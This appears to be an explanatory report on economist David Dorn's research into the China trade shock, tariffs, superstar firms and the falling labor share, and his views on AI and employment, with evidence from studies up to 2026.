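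*When Work Disappears* (2019) concerns marriage among young adults from 1990 to 2014. Import competition reduced young men's earnings relative to young women's. In the places where this happened, marriage and births declined and more children lived in poor, single-parent households. Dorn's usual example is Martinsville in southern Virginia, where furniture makers provided half of all jobs in 1990.

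The three economists and Kaveh Majlesi then studied elections from 2000 to 2016. Areas exposed to Chinese imports became less likely to elect moderates to Congress and more likely to elect politicians from the far left or, more often, the far right. In a separate note on the 2016 presidential election, they estimated that Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have voted for the Democratic candidate if Chinese imports had grown half as much. The estimate holds everything else constant, including what the candidates said about trade, so it is a better guide to the size of the effect than to what would have happened.

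*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) found that the damage from Chinese import competition was still visible in 2019, after the shock itself had ended. China's share of the American market for manufactured goods had risen from 2.0 percent in 2000 to 7.9 percent in 2007 and then leveled off. Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated that import competition had lowered manufacturing employment by 1.54 percent of the working-age population between 2000 and 2019, more than half of the total decline. Most of this loss still showed up as lower overall employment in 2019.

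### Places and people

A town can recover by attracting new workers while the people who lost their jobs stay poor. To distinguish the town's recovery from the workers', Dorn and his usual co-authors worked with Maggie Jones of the Census Bureau and Bradley Setzler on *Places versus People*. They followed individuals from 2000 to 2019 by linking employers' reports on nearly all private-sector workers in 43 states to census and tax records. The table compares a zone one standard deviation more exposed than average with an average zone. The first three rows are in percentage points of the zone's working-age population in 2000.

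| Change since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of current residents with jobs | −1.4 | −1.0 |

Zones exposed to Chinese imports gained more jobs than they lost, but their population grew faster than employment, so a smaller share of residents had work. The estimated decline in that share is too imprecise to rule out a full recovery by 2019. The new jobs were mostly in health care, schools, shops and restaurants. About 62 percent of the net gain was in jobs whose pay, adjusted for inflation, would have placed them in the lowest-paid third of jobs in 2000.

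Autor and colleagues found that workers moving from manufacturing to other local employers accounted for only 6 percent of job growth outside manufacturing. The new jobs went mainly to people who had been under 18 in 2000 and to immigrants in their first recorded American job. Women gained almost three times as many jobs as men. US-born Hispanic workers and foreign-born workers, mainly Asian, gained the most, while employment fell among US-born white and Black workers without college degrees.

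This finding qualifies a more optimistic account by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors. In a 2024 study of business locations, they found that about 40 percent of the shift from manufacturing to services caused by trade between 1997 and 2007 took place within firms. A company might shrink a factory in one region and expand its service operations in another. Firms could adapt this way even if their factory workers did not, and the data on individuals suggest that few of those workers moved into the new jobs.

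People who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 were about 1 percentage point less likely to have a job in 2010 if their zone was one standard deviation more exposed to Chinese imports. By 2019 the gap had narrowed to about 0.3 points, so the lasting damage was more to their pay than to their employment. Those who began in the bottom or middle third of earnings became less likely to reach the top third. This was true even of middle earners who stayed in manufacturing. Those who began in the top third had nearly caught up by 2019.

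Workers in exposed zones became less likely to take a job elsewhere, although economists had long assumed that workers leave places where jobs disappear. They may have lacked the money to move, wanted to stay near family, or benefited from falling local living costs. Borusyak and co-authors suggest another reason, that the places where these workers might have gone were also losing jobs to imports. The data do not show which explanation is right.

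### Did tariffs help?

In 2018 and 2019, the first Trump administration raised the average US tariff on Chinese goods from 3.1 to 21.0 percent, partly to bring factory jobs back. China raised its average tariff on American goods from 8.0 to 21.8 percent. In *Help for the Heartland?*, Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026) studied what happened to jobs and votes in commuting zones. They counted a zone as protected if its industries sold mainly to Americans and competed with imports that now faced higher tariffs. They counted a zone as exposed to foreign tariffs if its industries exported to countries that retaliated.

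US tariffs had no measurable effect on employment in protected zones at any point up to 2023. Foreign tariffs reduced employment in 2018 and 2019, especially in farming, but the effect faded. The government paid farmers more than $23 billion in compensation, which raised employment where the money went. Earlier studies mostly stopped in 2019, so firms may have needed more time to respond. Four more years of data make that less likely. Like the research on imports, the study compares zones, so it would miss much of the harm if tariffs made steel more expensive for every American manufacturer.

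The tariffs did help the Republican Party. Residents of protected zones became more likely to identify as Republicans and to vote for Donald Trump in 2020 and 2024, while retaliation did little to reduce this support. Many protected zones were in swing states, and the zones hit by retaliation were largely Republican strongholds already. The gains were largest where Chinese imports had done the most damage in the 2000s, although employment there did no better than elsewhere.

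Autor and colleagues found no sign that residents thought their incomes had improved. They think it more likely that voters rewarded Trump for confronting China, whether or not it brought jobs. An earlier version of the paper (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2024) also reported Republican gains in congressional elections, but the 2026 version covers only presidential elections. Other researchers found that retaliation cost Republicans votes in the 2018 midterms, so the political benefit may have taken time to appear.

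### Dorn's position on trade policy

Dorn wrote in *Globalization, automation, and the future of work* (June 2025) that trade brings significant overall gains. Consumers in every region and income group pay lower prices, while a much smaller group of workers bears the job losses. He does not conclude from the research on Chinese imports that the United States should have kept Chinese goods out. He added that the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 had failed to produce significant employment growth. In a September 2014 column, he had concluded that manufacturing employment was unlikely to recover.

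He also doubts that the overall gains from globalization will persuade the people who lose from it. He told the newspaper *NZZ* in July 2020 that an unemployed person in the Rust Belt will not come to like globalization just because many Chinese people have become richer.

He is less definite about what governments should do instead. *Places versus People* mentions support for struggling regions as a possible alternative to tariffs, but notes that researchers have hardly tested whether it works against damage from trade. In the 2025 statement, Dorn described workers' great difficulty in adapting as a puzzle. He wrote that it was still unclear whether they had not known about other jobs or had lacked the skills for them. Better information would help in the first case and retraining in the second.

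## Superstar firms and Dorn's views on AI and work

Dorn has studied which workers gain and lose from computers and imports. In his work on superstar firms, he studies how much of a country's income goes to workers as a whole. Labor's share of national income was fairly stable for much of the twentieth century but has since fallen in many countries. In the United States, the fall has been clearest since 2000. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2020, Autor, Dorn, Lawrence Katz, Christina Patterson and John Van Reenen proposed a new explanation, that sales have moved to superstar firms, which are highly productive, capture a large share of their market and pay a small share of their income to workers.

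### Why large firms have small labor shares

A firm's labor share is its payroll divided by its value added, which is its sales minus the cost of materials and other purchases. Suppose that one more unit costs *c* to make, and that labor accounts for a fraction α of this cost. The firm sells the unit for *m* × *c*, where *m* is the markup, the ratio of price to cost. For each unit, workers receive α × *c* and the firm takes in *m* × *c*, so

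labor share = α*c* ÷ *mc* = α ÷ *m*

If α is 0.72, a firm with a markup of 1.2 has a labor share of 60 percent, and a firm with a markup of 1.8 has a labor share of 40 percent. Both can pay the same wages, but the second firm earns more profit on each unit.

In the model, the most productive firms have the highest markups. They can charge less than their rivals and still keep a wide margin over their own low costs, because buyers respond less to price differences when prices are low.

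Some labor costs, such as pay for a head office or a design team, also hardly grow with output. This overhead pay divided by value added is its contribution to the labor share, so $10 million adds 10 percentage points at a firm with $100 million in value added but only 2 points at a firm with $500 million. A larger firm can therefore have a smaller labor share even if its markup is no higher.

The labor share of a whole industry can then fall without changing at any firm. Take two invented firms and leave out overhead:

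| | Labor share | Value added before | Value added after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A (markup 1.2) | 60% | $50 million | $20 million |
| Firm B (markup 1.8) | 40% | $50 million | $80 million |
| Industry's labor share | | 50% | 44% |

Autor and his co-authors suggest several reasons why sales might move to firms like B. Foreign competition and online price comparison make it easier for customers to leave expensive producers. Some services become more useful as more people join them. Large firms can also spread the cost of software over more sales, as Walmart has done with its systems for tracking inventory.

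But tougher competition also squeezes markups, which raises the labor share at each firm. Which of the two effects is larger depends on how unequal firms are in productivity. Under the Pareto distribution, which economists often assume in such models, the two effects cancel exactly, and the industry's labor share falls only if productivity is more skewed than that. Economists cannot observe this distribution directly, so they cannot tell from the model alone which effect is larger.

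### The census evidence

The five economists used the US Economic Census, which the government conducts every five years, for the period from 1982 to 2012. Their data cover six sectors with about 80 percent of American employment and output. The best figures are for manufacturing, where payroll fell by 16.1 points from about 41 percent of value added. They divided this fall into four parts:

- The average labor share of surviving firms, counting every firm equally, fell by 2.9 points.
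- Shifts among surviving firms toward those with low labor shares took off 13.2 points.
- Firms that closed had high labor shares, and their exit took off 5.1 points.
- New firms also had high labor shares, and their entry added 5.2 points.

The census has no value-added data for the other sectors, so Autor and colleagues compared payroll with sales. The table shows the changes in percentage points, which may not add up exactly because of rounding. Figures for the last two sectors begin in 1992.

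| Sector | Average surviving firm | Shifts among survivors | Exit and entry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −1.7 | −4.5 | −0.5 | −6.7 |
| Retail | +4.4 | −5.4 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Wholesale | +4.7 | −4.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Services | +1.7 | −0.8 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Utilities and transportation | +0.4 | −3.3 | +1.1 | −1.8 |
| Finance | +4.9 | −0.8 | −0.9 | +3.3 |

Shifts among surviving firms lowered the labor share in every sector, as the theory predicts. But the total changes outside manufacturing were small, and the share rose in services and finance. The ratio of payroll to sales is a crude measure of the labor share, and the national accounts show a clearer decline.

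The method used to separate changes within firms from shifts between them gives a corner shop the same weight as a national chain when it averages firms. If the chain's own labor share falls, most of that fall is therefore counted as a shift between firms. When Autor and colleagues tried methods that give large firms more weight, changes within firms mattered more, and they came mainly from the larger firms. So real superstar firms have probably both grown and reduced their labor shares, unlike firm B in the example.

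The theory also predicts that labor shares fall most where a few firms gain a larger share of sales. In manufacturing industries where the four largest firms' share of sales rose by 10 percentage points more than elsewhere over five years, labor's share of value added fell by about 1.5 points more. The link was negative in all six sectors and almost twice as strong in high-tech industries. It disappeared when the economists measured concentration by employment instead of sales. They expected this, since firms such as Google and Facebook can dominate a market with relatively few workers.

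How much of the national decline this explains is much less certain. Outside finance, rising concentration accounts for about half of the fall in payroll relative to sales, but in manufacturing, where the fall was largest, it accounts for only a tenth. Estimates based on manufacturing markups range from less than a fifth of the fall to all of it, depending on how markups are measured. Some of these measures are calculated from the labor share, so using them partly assumes the link being tested. Autor and colleagues call all their estimates of the effect's size highly speculative.

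### Rival explanations

Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon blame weaker competition. They argue that American authorities have enforced antitrust law less strictly, which lets large firms keep rivals out. If so, markups should rise and labor shares should fall at most firms in an industry. In the census data, however, the fall in the labor share in industries that became more concentrated came mainly from shifts between firms.

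Industries that became more concentrated also had faster growth in patents and productivity, which is hard to explain if their leading firms are merely protected from competition. These correlations are weak, however, so much of the rise in concentration could have other causes. In manufacturing, increases in the four largest firms' share of sales have a correlation of 0.13 with growth in value added per worker, and 0.06 with productivity growth after allowing for equipment, energy and other inputs.

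Europe offers another test, because its authorities have been stricter with large firms. Philippon and Gutiérrez, writing with Robin Döttling, found that concentration had fallen there. OECD researchers used more complete company records and found that it had risen between 2001 and 2012. They traced the disagreement to gaps in the commercial database that Philippon and his coauthors had used. If the OECD researchers are right, weak American enforcement cannot be the main cause of rising concentration, because it rose in Europe too.

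A firm could also win its market fairly and then use its position to block newcomers. The 2020 article does not rule this out, and the largest firms have become harder to displace. Of the 500 largest listed American firms in 2015, 82 percent had been in the top 500 five years earlier, compared with 66 percent of those in 2000. The UBS Center's profile of Dorn describes the growth of superstar firms as a concern because of monopoly power and because income from capital goes mostly to the rich.

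Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger found that the average markup of listed American firms rose from 1.2 in 1980 to 1.6 in 2016. This largely agrees with the superstar account, since a higher markup means a lower labor share. But the rise could reflect either weaker competition or the growth of efficient firms. The markup of a typical firm helps distinguish the two, because weaker competition across an industry should raise it too. In manufacturing, one method shows the average markup, weighted by firm size, rising from 1.2 in 1982 to 1.8 in 2012. The median markup rose much less, and by some methods it was flat or fell.

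Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter found that concentration was falling locally while it rose nationally. For example, ten equally large towns might have one independent shop each. If a chain opens a shop in every town and takes half of the sales, the largest firm's national share rises from 10 to 50 percent, but the largest firm's share in each town falls from 100 to 50 percent. Shoppers have more choice, so rising national concentration does not necessarily mean weaker competition. The finding would support the superstar account over the antitrust one, at least for shops and local services. But many of their local sales figures are estimates, and other researchers who measured local concentration by employment disagree about whether it rose or fell.

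Chinese imports, the subject of Dorn's best-known research, do not seem to explain the fall in labor's share. In manufacturing industries that faced more Chinese imports, payroll fell, but value added fell by more, so labor's share tended to rise.

### Dorn on automation and AI

After the 2013 *New York Times* essay with Autor, Dorn wrote again about the effects of computers on work in *The Rise of the Machines* (2015). He discussed artificial intelligence in *Digitalization in the Labor Market and the Consequences for Society*, an undated University of Zurich interview from after 2016. He explained that in ordinary automation a programmer has to define how the machine should react to each situation, while in machine learning the computer works out what to do from a large amount of data. This matters for his earlier research, which assumed that computers replace people only in tasks with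 explicit rules.

Dorn thought that a machine trained on past data could not develop a truly novel idea and would struggle with fundamentally new situations. Such situations occur in research and management, but also in less-skilled jobs that involve the needs of individual customers. He also warned that a computer might recommend only men for promotion because companies had mostly promoted men in the past.

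In the same interview, he said that technological change had slowed considerably since the 1970s, contrary to what newspapers suggest. He would welcome a major breakthrough because it would create more wealth to help the middle class. He wanted governments to meet the basic needs of people who lose their jobs and help them find work, and he wanted schools to teach creativity, problem-solving and communication rather than memorization.

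By 2024 ChatGPT had made AI a public issue, and consulting firms were predicting large effects on highly educated workers. In *Less Inequality with AI*, Dorn told Stefan Stöcklin that these firms overestimated the changes and overlooked the occupations that AI would create. He argued that people who fear mass unemployment wrongly assume that humans and machines divide a fixed amount of work. New technology also creates new fields of work, as digital information systems did.

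Dorn gave the example of drug research in a public debate that November with the Zurich computer scientist Abraham Bernstein, which Stöcklin (2024) reported in *We will not be redundant*. If AI helps drug researchers find more promising substances, companies may expand their research, because many diseases still lack good treatments. If AI halves the work needed for each substance but companies study three times as many, research employment rises by half. If they study only 50% more, it falls by a quarter. The outcome depends on how much more of the product people want, which Dorn accepted is an open question in many fields.

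The argument is about the total number of jobs, not who gets them. The distinction matters because, in Dorn's own research on Chinese imports, new jobs in the affected towns went mostly to people other than the former factory workers.

"AI is not turning the world upside down, I don't see a revolution," Dorn said in the debate. He saw no sign of large-scale job losses and expected AI to help people with individual tasks, such as writing, illustration and programming. Bernstein thought a revolution was under way but agreed that AI would not replace entire occupations, because it was not yet advanced enough to take over entire activities.

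Dorn was also more cautious than Autor, who hoped that AI could restore the middle of the job market. Computers took over routine work, but Autor thought AI could supply expert knowledge to people without advanced training. Nurses might then analyze X-rays, and legal staff with basic training might make decisions that now require a lawyer. Dorn found this plausible for some occupations but thought there was too little data to tell. He expected existing trends to continue in the near future, with more automation of certain tasks in services and production.

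In June 2025 Dorn mentioned AI only briefly, writing that worries about job security were growing as it changed workplaces. His 2024 remarks are the latest detailed ones found for this report. None of these statements deals with AI safety or catastrophic risk.

### The evidence by late 2026

Economists now have some of the data that Dorn lacked in 2024. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a study from the Danish central bank, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) followed firms that first used AI in 2023. They estimated each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022, then measured how far employment later departed from it. By late 2025, employment at firms using AI was about 11 percent below trend relative to similar firms that did not use it. The gap was about 25 percent in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks and 7 percent in others.

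The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers, which were about 15 percent below trend. These firms hired fewer people rather than dismissing more, and wages did not change. Their workforces grew older, as Autor and Dorn had found in 2009 for declining American occupations. If the firms maintained their sales with fewer workers, their labor shares also fell. That change would have occurred within small firms, whereas the superstar theory describes a shift to large ones.

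Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, since firms may have decided to adopt AI and hire less as part of the same strategy. These firms are also too small to have much effect on total employment in Denmark. Industries with many AI-exposed jobs did lose workers, but the study attributes only about a quarter of the loss to firms that adopted AI.

German evidence is similar. The ifo Institut's *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026) describes an indicator that compares employment and hiring by age in 140 occupations. The indicator shows fewer young entrants in jobs highly exposed to AI, while total employment is stable. Ketheeswaran's *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?* (2026) also found no general decline in employment, but a small but growing negative effect on younger people.

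In a survey by the ifo Institut and the job platform Stepstone, 29 percent of German personnel managers were hiring no beginners, and only 4 percent of those managers named AI and automation as a reason (*Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein*, 2026). Managers may not see every indirect effect of AI on their hiring, but their answers suggest that much of the problem has other causes.

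So far, Dorn has been right that AI would not soon cause mass job losses. His view that it would mainly help with individual tasks now looks less certain. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that public AI models can complete, about half of the time, tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. These are largely software tasks with answers that can be checked, and most occupations involve much other work. Still, Bernstein thought occupations were safe because AI could not take over entire activities, and that no longer holds for much of programming. The Danish figures end in 2025, so they don't cover how firms have responded to the newest models.

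Dorn also said in the 2024 debate that training by AI helps inexperienced workers gain experience faster. A recent experiment by Autor and six Google employees casts doubt on this, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*. The researchers gave an AI drafting assistant to a randomly chosen two thirds of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. After 90 days, access to the assistant had raised draft quality by 0.38 standard deviations. But when the researchers took it away and tested the lawyers' own judgment, only those with at least seven years of experience had improved on average.

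The result supports part of Autor's earlier hope, since junior lawyers produced better work while they had the tool. It also gives some support to Dorn's caution, because the lawyers did not become more expert. Google ran and paid for the study, which covered one profession for three months and did not test whether people without legal training could do lawyers' work.

Autor told Lichtenberg that he does not expect AI to eliminate large numbers of jobs overall. He worries that it will destroy some specialties while creating others, and that the people who lose their careers will generally not be the ones who get the new jobs.
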